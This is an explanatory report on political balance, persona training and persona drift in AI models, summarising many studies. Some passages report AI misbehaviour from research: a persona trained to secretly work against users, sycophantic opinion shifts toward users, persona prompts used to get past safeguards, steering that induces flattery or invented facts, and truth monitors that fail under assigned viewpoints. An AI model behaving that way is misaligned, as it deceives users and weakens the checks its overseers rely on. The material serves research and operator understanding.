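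The word limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini nearly always fitted both sides into 30 words. But an operator that asks for short answers, perhaps to fit on a phone, may unintentionally make them more one-sided. Harwick's 150-word limit leaves more room for both sides.

The Post's method also counts an answer as balanced if it mentions both sides, even if it favours one. The blogger had newer models rescore the answers from the last row of the table for any preference. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of them, and Claude did in 29.5%. So the Post's figures overstate how often people hear only one side, but GPT-5.5 usually leans left when it presents both.

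### What balance requires when the evidence favours one side

All of these tests take equal treatment as the goal, at least by default, which some critics think is a mistake when the evidence is unequal. If an answer gives one paragraph to the scientific consensus on climate change and another to its opponents, a reader could reasonably conclude that scientists are evenly split. Phan and colleagues count this false balance as a form of manipulation because it lends credibility to a fringe view. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so demanding a conservative answer amounts to treating facts as opinions. The models' heavier hedging of the case against environmental policies might also be partly justified if the evidence for that case is weaker.

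Defenders of balance reply that evidence alone settles few political questions. Hall told Schaul that a chatbot can simply state the speed of light, but that on most political questions "you have to add your values on top". An answer that sides with one position therefore depends on somebody's values, and a chatbot gives that answer to millions of people. Hall also points out that what people regard as facts today may not be facts tomorrow.

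Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, add the practical argument that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides, and that one source everybody trusts is better than rival sources for rival camps. They call an answer neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping that approval equal. To test this, they showed answers on 20 issues to 7,434 Americans. GPT-5.4 wrote each side's case, a balanced answer with a paragraph for each side, and a default answer with minimal prompting. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

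| Answer | People on the liberal side | People on the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Liberal case only | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Conservative case only | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 |

People approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers that took their own side. Abortion was an exception, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer. Some participants rejected balance itself, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

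Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone can be completely neutral. A moderate position is still a position, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Hall concedes that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo. If so, an operator should decide which values it won't compromise on and tell users what they are. But Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that balance is pointless, because neutrality comes in degrees even if no model can be completely neutral.

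Much of this disagreement goes away when an answer separates facts from values. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and deliberately left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Their results therefore support balance on questions about values but don't test it on questions of fact. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Harwick's assistant should state the trial's limits plainly, then set out the competing views about who should pay.

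Tariffs are harder, because people disagree about whether the evidence has settled the matter. The blogger argues that there is ample evidence that tariffs do harm and that most Republicans used to cite it, so scepticism about tariffs isn't left-wing. A supporter could accept that tariffs raise prices and still want them in order to protect an industry. An agent can state the evidence on prices without hedging and also present that argument fairly. But many readers may see even an accurate statement as biased, and Hall acknowledges that this is a weakness of any test based on perceptions.

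### When a request for balance changes only the tone

Suppose Harwick's assistant has told a resident that the charge is the fairest way to cut traffic, and the council asks for more balance. The assistant could reply, "This is a complex issue that needs careful consideration, but the charge seems the fairest option." That changes only the tone, because the resident learns nothing new about the other side. The assistant would change the substance if it added that hospital staff who start at five can't take a bus, or if it withdrew its verdict.

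In Westwood and colleagues' study, the instruction to be neutral seems to have affected both the arguments and the vocabulary of the answers. Google's answer on the death penalty contained real arguments for each side, but neutral answers generally were also more likely to include words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance". We can't tell from people's ratings how much of the improvement came from the arguments and how much from the vocabulary.

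Phan and colleagues tried to measure separately how directly and substantively a model helps and whether it frames opposing subjects alike. They asked models to praise or criticise each subject in 50 pairs, such as socialism and capitalism. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website. With the instructions, the framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, as many answers went from fully to only partly helpful.

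The users in that test had asked for one side, so an answer full of caveats served them worse. A resident who asks whether the charge is a good idea hasn't made that choice and would probably benefit from hearing the other side. An operator can ask the agent for balance on open questions and full help with one-sided requests. An instruction such as "Give the strongest objection and say what the trial could not show" leaves less room for empty hedging than "be balanced".

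## Training a viewpoint into the model

An operator can also fine-tune a model until it expresses a viewpoint without being told to in a system prompt. Developers use much the same approach, called character training, to give their assistants traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the full details of their methods, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released an open version in *Open Character Training* (2025).

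### From a description to a character

Maiya and colleagues gave 11 personas to each of three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas included a sarcastic one, a poetic one, a loving one and one that secretly works against the user. They trained a separate copy of the model for each persona, using a five-step process that included testing.

1. They wrote about ten first-person statements describing the character. One of the statements for the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease".
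2. They put the statements in the system prompt of a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, and had it answer questions in character. The small model answered the same questions without seeing the statements.
3. They trained the small model on the paired answers using direct preference optimization (DPO). This method adjusts the weights so that the in-character answer becomes more likely and the ordinary answer less likely.
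4. They had the trained model write 10,000 texts about itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and hold 2,000 conversations with itself. They then trained it on these texts, which contained details that the original statements lacked. A nonchalant Llama, for example, wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".
5. They tested the finished model with no description in its prompt.

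Harwick's council could follow the same steps, starting from a statement such as "I think a congestion charge is the fairest way to cut traffic". But most of Maiya and colleagues' personas are about manner rather than opinions. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the Llama models trained on different personas all declined, each in its own style. The results therefore show how firmly training can fix a character, but they are only indirect evidence of how firmly it can fix a political view.

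To test how firmly the models held their personas, the team added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally to 500 requests. A separate program tried to identify which of the 11 personas had produced each answer. Models that had the persona only in their system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Models trained to have the persona stayed recognisable more often on average.

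In another test, the original model gave the first answer out of character, and the trained model had to continue when the user wrote "Tell me more". The program's score for identifying the personas, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. It was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models that had skipped the fourth step, in which the model writes about itself. This supports including that step, but the test included no prompted models, so it can't show that training beats prompting.

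Maiya and colleagues report that training had little effect on general ability, except for the harmful persona, which had learned to give subtly wrong answers. But Qwen's score on a test of truthfulness fell by about seven points even under a persona meant to tell people hard truths.

### Does training hold better than a prompt?

In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues published Personascope, a set of tests for how deeply a model takes on a persona, and reached a different conclusion. They had models play Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie. Some models received the persona in a system prompt, some were given examples of the character's answers, and some had been fine-tuned. GPT-4.1 judged each version's answers to 30 test items.

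The tests produce two scores from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth measures whether the model identifies as the character, denies being an AI or playing a role, and puts the character ahead of its role as an assistant. It also measures whether the model stays in character under pressure, such as when a user asks it to drop any role and say what it really is. Value drift measures whether the persona makes the model behave worse, mainly by helping with harmful requests or giving objectionable answers to moral questions.

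These are the scores for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort.

| Method | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that a special tag switches on | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Short system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The system prompt also matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity when GPT-4.1 played Stalin. Berczi and colleagues conclude that a two-sentence prompt can instill a persona at least as deeply as fine-tuning, but only on permissive models, which take on personas readily. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached a depth of 0.96, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.35.

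The prompt's wording also mattered. The original prompt told GPT-4.1 to answer every question in character. With only "You are Lord Voldemort" as the prompt, depth was still 0.85 but value drift fell to 0.18. An operator that wants a persona's values to affect the answers should ask for that explicitly.

Value drift measures only movement towards harm, so the Marie Curie persona scored close to zero even when a model fully adopted it. Harwick's planner would probably score close to zero too, however strongly it argued for the charge.

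A commenter on the post objected that *Open Character Training* had found a large gap on adversarial prompts between prompting and proper fine-tuning, and asked whether large models are simply better than small ones at following a system prompt. Both teams pressed their models to drop the persona, so the disagreement must have some other cause, and several are possible.

Model size is one plausible explanation. Maiya and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, gave system prompts no priority in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests. Berczi and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama but didn't fine-tune it, so their comparison is based on GPT-4.1 playing two villains.

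The training also differed. Maiya and colleagues trained on contrasting pairs of answers and then on the model's own writing. Berczi and colleagues seem to have used a simpler method, at least for the version with the tag, which they trained on harmless facts about the character, so their result may show only that a good prompt works better than modest fine-tuning.

The two teams also measured different things, so a model could easily pass one test and fail the other. Personascope's depth score depends mostly on how the model identifies itself, and GPT-4.1's training data presumably included a great deal about Voldemort. Maiya and colleagues' program checked whether ordinary answers still sounded like the persona.

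Models differ in how they respond to persona prompts. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, react less to a persona prompt than models trained on example answers. Two models of the same size could therefore give opposite results.

An experiment could settle most of this by giving a small and a large model from the same family the same persona through a system prompt, a simple fine-tune and full character training. The researchers would then apply the same pressure to all six versions and score them by both methods. If the prompt did badly only in the small model, size would be the explanation. If full character training still worked best in the large model, Berczi and colleagues' fine-tune would have been too weak a comparison.

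Training a character into a model can partly protect it against a prompt that contradicts it. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) tested this by training a model in beneficial traits and then prompting it with the persona of a bad medical adviser. The model's average alignment score on health questions fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the score of a model without the training fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The training roughly halved the drop.

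### Agents trained to represent political parties

In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) trained agents to hold party positions and had them negotiate a coalition agreement. The agents represented N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld, the three parties that governed Flanders after the 2019 election. The researchers chose training because earlier work had found that prompted agents often give in to the majority in debates.

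They started with Gemma 3 27B and divided each party's 2019 manifesto into passages. For every policy in a passage, the model wrote a question that a citizen might ask, an answer that defended the policy, and an answer that opposed it or avoided taking a side.

The researchers first fine-tuned a version of the model on each party's own answers, so that it said "we will" instead of "the party proposes". They then used DPO to make it prefer those answers to neutral or hostile ones. During the talks, software also searched the party's manifesto and gave the agent up to five relevant passages at each turn.

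The agents negotiated over 22 policy areas. A formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks, drafted an agreement on each area and refined it over four rounds. The researchers used the N-VA model for this role but instructed it in the system prompt to act as a neutral broker. They ran the simulation three times.

Another model, Qwen3.6 27B, then traced the proposals back to the manifestos. About 57% came from a party's manifesto, intact or weakened, and 14% combined ideas from several parties. The other 29% had no basis in any manifesto. A guarantee against forced school mergers, for example, came directly from N-VA's manifesto, but the agents invented a target of spending 1.15% of national income on education. When Qwen compared the proposals with the real 2019 agreement, it found 10% of them in full and another 36% in part.

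N-VA had the most influence in all three runs, with an average share of 40%, compared with 32% for CD&V and 28% for Open Vld. N-VA was also the largest party in the real coalition, so the ranking is realistic. But the set-up favoured N-VA, because its model drafted the agreements and had information about each party's voting power.

In early tests, the researchers used an untrained model as the formateur, and it favoured the moderate parties even though it had the same information about voting power. This suggests that a trained lean can persist despite an instruction to be neutral, although the researchers mention these tests only in passing.

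The study doesn't show that the agents needed training to stay partisan, because Van Mulders and colleagues didn't run the same talks with prompted agents. They leave that comparison to future work. They also haven't checked Qwen's labels against human experts' judgement.

### What a viewpoint looks like inside the model

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every fragment of text it processes. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers per fragment. A direction is a way of changing those numbers together in fixed proportions.

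In a layer with only two numbers, 2 and 1, a direction might raise the first by 0.6 and lower the second by 0.8 per step. Five steps would change them to 5 and −3. Researchers call this adding a vector. The later layers then use the changed numbers, so the model may write something different even though its prompt and weights are unchanged.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) found that political perspective corresponds roughly to a direction of this kind. They prompted three open models to write statements as each of 552 American politicians, almost all members of Congress. They recorded activations in the models' attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different places in the text.

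For each head, the researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the activations to predict each politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale based on voting records. They tested these sums on politicians not used in the fitting. In the best heads, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was about 0.85, compared with about 0.15 when they shuffled the politicians' scores. More complicated formulas did hardly any better, so they call the representation linear.

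To check whether the models had only memorised facts about famous politicians, Kim and colleagues used the same sums to predict the slant of 400 news outlets when the models wrote in the outlets' names. The correlations were still between 0.72 and 0.80, so the sums reflected something more general.

The researchers then changed the activations while the models wrote short essays on nine issues:

x′ = x + α × σ × θ

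Here x is a head's activation, θ is the direction, σ is how much the activations normally vary, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards conservative text and a negative α towards liberal text. All three models shifted as intended, and the correlation between α and the essays' slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two. When α went beyond 30 in either direction, the essays stopped making sense.

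Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a similar method for character traits. Given a description of a trait such as sycophancy, software generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's activations in the two cases. Adding the sycophancy vector made the models flatter users, and adding the hallucination vector made them make up facts. Persona vectors are closely related to the direction that Lu and colleagues found between the default assistant and characters such as ghosts.

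A persona vector also becomes active before the model starts to answer, so a developer can use it to predict which trait is about to appear. Developers can use the vector to screen training data before fine-tuning, because data that strongly activates it tends to strengthen the corresponding trait in the finished model.

Adding a political vector is a crude way to give an agent a viewpoint. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, then steered the model along it as it completed phrases such as "Medicare for All would". Steering left produced praise for a fairer system, and steering right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". In the second completion, the model attributed this view to a real Republican congressman and included a quotation that Tam could not trace to him.

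Removing the partisan direction didn't reliably make the model neutral either. Without it, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that partisanship may involve more than one direction, or that later layers may restore the removed one.

The partisan direction remains in a model after its developer's own training. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a companion study, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The earlier version often completed political phrases as an activist would, while the assistant set out several perspectives. The assistant's activations varied less than a quarter as much along the partisan direction, but Tam could still push it into writing partisan text.

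A persona prompt changes how concepts relate to one another inside a model, rather than only moving the model along one fixed direction. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave eight models one-line system prompts such as "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and measured the relationships between thousands of common words inside the models. In Llama 3.1 8B without a prompt, how liberal a word was had almost no correlation with how good it was (0.02). That correlation was 0.75 under the liberal prompt, while under the conservative prompt, how conservative a word was had a correlation of 0.79 with how good it was.

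Kozlowski and colleagues built detectors for truth and morality from a model's internal states, using uncontroversial statements and no persona. When they applied the detectors to models with political personas, the ratings of controversial statements became politically slanted. A monitor built this way on the ordinary assistant may therefore be least reliable when an operator has assigned the model a strong viewpoint.

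### When training changes more than the operator intended

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its answers on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics. In one version the answers leaned right, for example by emphasising free markets, and in another they leaned left. The answers were dry and factually defensible, did not mention parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's screening of training data.

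Both versions also shifted on subjects that never came up in the training, such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning version moved an average of 0.19 to the right on these subjects, and the left-leaning version moved 0.17 to the left. Some answers were extreme. A chattier right-leaning version endorsed pseudoscience about race and IQ, and the left-leaning one argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

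The training even affected choices between physical directions. On questions such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, the original model picked the right-hand or equivalent option 47% of the time, compared with 54% for the right-leaning version and 42% for the left-leaning version. Graham and colleagues think this may be a shallow association with the words, since choices between east and west didn't change.

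Putting five of the training examples in the original model's system prompt moved its answers on economics most of the way to those of the fine-tuned model. On other subjects, fine-tuning moved the answers considerably further than the prompt did. So even when a prompt and fine-tuning produce the same opinion on the intended subject, fine-tuning may have changed the model's answers on other subjects much more.

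An operator could easily train a political viewpoint into a model by accident. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 50 pieces of workplace advice in the style of a diversity consultant moved it to the left about 90% as far as training it on left-leaning economics did. The economics training had a much smaller effect on Gemma 3 12B, which moved 0.04 to the right or 0.09 to the left.

The direction in which fine-tuning shifts a model's views isn't always predictable. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies' political answers changed, but in similar ways and without a clear liberal or conservative lean. Both also gave confused explanations,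 so some of the change may have been noise.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers less stable when it plays other personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how stable a model's answers were when it was asked the same question several times under the same persona. Stability fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, and by 60% after harmless training. An operator who fine-tunes a model and then prompts it to play a persona may therefore get less predictable answers.

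Developers have some ways to limit these effects. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics data with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the right-leaning model shifted significantly in only two of ten subject areas. The left-leaning model still shifted in all ten, but by about half as much as before.

Some training data, such as wrong answers to maths problems, made models more sycophantic or malicious. Anthropic's researchers reduced this effect by adding the vector for the unwanted trait only during training. Because the vector already supplied the trait, the model learned much less of it from the data. The model lost little general ability with this method, whereas subtracting the vector after training made it less capable.

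Before fine-tuning its assistant, Harwick's council could put a few of the training examples in a prompt and ask about policing, schools and other subjects unrelated to the examples. Graham and colleagues recommend this as an easy way to preview the effects of fine-tuning, but in their tests the fine-tuned model's answers sometimes shifted on subjects where the prompted model's had not. So the council would have to ask the same questions again after training.

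## How long a persona lasts in a long session

Most tests of personas last only a few messages, but a working agent may deal with the same user for hours. Over such a session, persona drift can change the agent's manner, such as its tone and vocabulary, or the views it states. Residents lose little if Harwick's assistant gradually sounds less like a planner, but if it supports the congestion charge at the start of a conversation and opposes it by the end, they can't tell what the council's position is. Most studies of drift measure manner, so their results may not apply to views.

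### Putting questions to a copy of the agent

Asking an agent about its persona in the middle of a conversation could remind it of the persona and change the result, so researchers question a copy of the agent instead. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) simulated conversations between a persona seeking advice and a second model, and measured drift.

1. Before the conversation, give the model its persona and ask three questions. One is "What values or principles guide how you make decisions in this situation?" The others ask how the persona copes with stress and what motivates it at this stage of life.
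2. Let the conversation run.
3. At chosen turns, send the same model the same system prompt and the conversation so far, and ask the three questions again. Keep the questions and answers out of the real conversation.
4. Turn each answer into an embedding and compare it with the embedding of the first answer to that question.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, as in Kröger and Barkett's test for altered prompts:

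drift = 1 − cos(first answer, later answer)

A score of 0 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and a higher score means the answers differ more in meaning. Luo and Laban also switched off the randomness in the model's word choice, so that any difference would come mostly from the conversation.

The score doesn't show why an answer changed. A persona who starts out anxious about a debt and gets good advice might well sound calmer after twenty messages, and the score would count that as drift.

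How the software presents the conversation history can also affect drift. Luo and Laban compared an ordinary transcript with one that labelled each message as the agent's own or its partner's. Drift was lower with the new labels in eight of nine comparisons (three questions in each of three models). The reductions were small, at most 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 2.

### Does the model stop attending to its prompt?

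SPASM's procedure builds on one that Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk for eight rounds. They then returned to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own prompt as the rounds went on and began to follow its partner's. The prompts covered things like language, format and character, so the drift was mainly in the model's manner.

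Li and colleagues suspected that personas fade because of how the model distributes its attention. When a model produces the next fragment of text, it gives every earlier fragment a weight, and these weights add up to 1. As the conversation grows, the system prompt shares that total with more text. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-word system prompt would get half the total weight in a 400-word input but only 1% in a 20,000-word input.

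The team tracked the prompt's share of attention in one small part of a related model, Llama 2 7B. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Evenly spread attention would have produced a steadier decline. The team called this drop attention decay and proposed it as a cause of drift, but acknowledged showing only that the two occur together.

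Later work partly supports them. *Style Amnesia* (2025) examined a speech model that was told to talk fast or slowly. The model followed the instruction less and less, and the share of its attention that went to the instruction fell from about 8% in the first reply to less than 0.6% in the fourth.

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave small models two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and measured how much the models' internal states still differed. In trained models, the difference shrank by roughly a third each time the text doubled in length. When Xiang raised the weight on the prompt to make up for the growing text, the decline stopped or reversed. This experiment is better evidence of the cause than a correlation would be, though the models were far smaller than those that operators deploy.

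Xiang also warns that attention weights alone are misleading. Models often put a lot of attention on the very first fragment of the input, and this doesn't reflect the prompt's content. Later text can also carry the prompt's influence. For example, an assistant that has already written five replies in French is likely to write a sixth, even with little attention on the original instruction.

Other findings are harder to explain by attention. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) studied audio models that failed to recall an earlier recording. Their attention to the recording did not fall as the conversation grew, and it did not predict their errors. The study tested memory, so attention could still matter for personas. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levels off. This is compatible with attention decay, because the prompt's share of attention also falls more slowly as the conversation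 gets longer.

How quickly a persona fades depends on the type of conversation too. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play characters such as HAL 9000 for more than 100 rounds. The models' answers gradually became more like those they gave with no persona, even though every conversation fitted within their input limits. This happened faster when users asked for things like recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character. Interview questions probably help maintain the persona because they keep bringing the character up. Replies to practical requests may also be longer, which would make the persona prompt a smaller share of the text the model reads. The researchers scored style, background knowledge and personality traits, so their study also doesn't show what happens to an assigned opinion.

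### When the default assistant drifts

The characters in that study drifted towards the default assistant, but the default assistant can also drift. Lu and colleagues measured this using the 275 roles with which they had mapped characters inside three open models. They took a model's average internal activity when it answered as itself and subtracted the average for the roles it had fully adopted. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how closely the model's internal state resembles that of the default assistant.

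GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2 played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The tested models had no system prompt. They stayed close to the default assistant in coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where a reply fell on the axis. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the model near the assistant persona. Emotional disclosures moved it away, as did demands that it describe its own experience. So the number of turns seems to matter less than what the user has just written, although in a real conversation the earlier turns lead up to that message.

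This kind of drift can change what a model claims as well as how it sounds. In one staged conversation, Qwen 3 32B at first hedged about whether it was conscious. The user kept insisting that it was and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen eventually told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

To prevent this, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

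h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity, v is the axis (with length 1), h·v is the activity's current position along that axis, and τ is the minimum position allowed. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the method adds 2 in the direction of the assistant. If the position is 7, the method changes nothing.

At the best settings, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safeguards, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers had to search for those settings, because others made the model safer but less able. Capping also requires access to the model's internals, which an operator renting a commercial model doesn't have. And because it holds a model near the default assistant, it may weaken a persona that the operator wants. That would probably matter little for a transport planner,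 which is already close to the assistant, but a lot for a ghost in a game.

### Drift in long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that coding keeps a model stable. The researchers collected 57 real sessions of people working with coding agents. For their main comparison, they tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns.

At 12 points in the session, the researchers copied the session so far and, in the copy, asked the model to set the task aside and answer an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length. One model said it had no preferences after the filler but chose Python after the real session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). On questions about coding and their own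 tastes, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler.

| | Lu and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coding conversations | Simulated, up to 15 turns | Real, up to 2,484 user turns |
| Models | Three open models | 23 models from ten organisations |
| What they measured | Internal activity during the task | Answers to questions that interrupt the task |
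| Compared with | The default assistant and many roles | The same question after filler |
| Result | Slight drift | Drift of at least 0.3 points in 17 models |

The two results can both be right. Lu and colleagues observed models that were still helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask a personal question. A model could remain a steady assistant during the task and still answer a personal question differently afterwards. But the personal question can't be the whole cause, because the models in the control condition were asked it too.

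Session length doesn't explain the drift either. Across the 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly after that. Shuffled text from a session, or text from an unrelated one, had a similar effect. The average score also hardly changed over 169 compactions, in which coding agents replace older messages in a long session with a summary, so compaction didn't seem to reset the agent's manner.

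The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. All 23 models read a transcript that Claude had written, so some may have picked up Claude's style instead of drifting from their own. The result also depended heavily on the judge. The main judge's scores fell by an average of 0.165 points across all the sessions, but the five judge models disagreed about whether scores fell on average at all. A simple count of features such as hedging phrases, which needs no judge, did show a shift. The differences between models look more reliable than the averages. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

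The models' tone and willingness to state a preference changed, though they nearly always still identified themselves as AI assistants. This is mostly a drift in manner, but it could matter to an operator who has told an agent not to share its opinions.

### When stated views change

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models 51 political questions, had them read up to 80,000 words of political writing, and asked the questions again. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, GPT-5 13.5% and GPT-OSS-120B 6.7%. When the models instead researched the subjects themselves, they changed between 1.7% and 10.8% of their answers. The lowest figures may be little more than ordinary variation between answers to the same question.

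Debating another model had a larger effect on most of the models tested. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions. When one model tried to persuade another, the second model's stated positions shifted early and then settled, but the actions it chose kept changing as the conversation went on. An operator who checks only what an agent says could miss a later change in what it does.

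Users can also shift a model's view quickly. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined 300 conversations with ten models and found that the model gave the same verdict in the first and fifth turns in only 31.5% of them. Typically, the model began neutral and moved towards the user's side. This is sycophancy, and five turns are too few for session length to be the main cause.

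An assistant sometimes should change its view during a session. If a resident points out to Harwick's assistant that the main bridge was shut during the trial, it should stop claiming that the charge caused the whole fall in traffic. But it's a problem for the council if the assistant stops supporting the charge because the resident has repeated a complaint five times. Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish between these cases.

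Geng and colleagues assigned no personas, so the views that changed were the models' defaults. None of these studies tested how long a political conviction set in the system prompt lasts through a long session. SPASM comes closest because it includes a question about values, but its score measures only how far an answer moved, not which values the persona dropped. An operator can't assume that a conviction fades as fast as a speaking style, or that it lasts longer.

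### When a resumed session loses its system prompt

A persona can also disappear all at once. The agent Paul lost its persona when its software resumed a session without including the persona in the system prompt.

Fraile Navarro's tests linked the agent's failure to the absence of the persona from its system prompt. They ruled out the initial suspicion of drift, which was that a series of automated check-ins before the failure had worn the persona down. With the persona in the system prompt, the agent did not fail in any of 46 tests, including an exact replay of the original conversation. Without it, all ten sessions failed after a single check-in, and 15 check-ins had no worse effect than one.

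After the fault, the system prompt had shrunk from 44,654 characters to 27,478, and what remained came from the software that ran the agent. The conversation history still described Paul, but the system prompt no longer instructed the model to be Paul, and the model fell back on its default identity as Claude. Restoring the persona fixed the problem in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it. In five other conversations, he removed the persona and then put it back, and each time the agent returned to speaking as Paul.

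Arguing with the agent worked less well, and it went back to normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions where the user contradicted it. In ten sessions where the user's message didn't mention Paul by name, the agents replied without any obvious sign of trouble, yet all ten said they were Claude when asked. Operators who read only the conversation would miss this failure, so they need to log the full input, including the system prompt.

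These experiments covered one model and one set of software, and they tested identity, not opinions. If Harwick's software had the same fault, the assistant would lose the sentence instructing it to support the charge, but its earlier arguments for the charge would still be in the history. Those arguments might keep it supporting the charge for a while, just as a human exchange full of references to Paul kept the agent in that persona, but nobody has tested this.

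### Which reminders work

If the persona is still in the system prompt but its influence is fading, the operator can remind the model of it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

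The software inserted reminders that each applied only to the next reply. Reminders came either at three fixed points or whenever the score had moved more than about four points from its starting value. Each group's average score started between 26 and 28.

| Reminder | Timing | Average final score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
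| The same two sentences | After drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| The full persona again | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| The full persona again | After drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| A new instruction about the behaviour that had changed | After drift | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending reminders only after the persona had slipped showed no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, even though it usually led to more reminders. Repeating the full persona worked modestly better than the short reminder.

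The content of the reminder mattered most. For the method in the last row, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote two to four sentences on what to correct. The 87% probably overstates how well this method works, because that model saw the same 18 symptom ratings that the judges used to score the result. Leins and colleagues also found that no reminder stopped the drift completely. With fixed reminders, the score held roughly steady just after a reminder and fell by about five points in the stretches without one.

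Ding and colleagues tried a short exchange reminding the model that it is an AI without preferences. This restored nearly full scores in almost every model, but the reminder more or less supplied the answer the judge was looking for. The exchange also helped models follow formatting rules, though no more than a similar exchange that didn't mention a persona.

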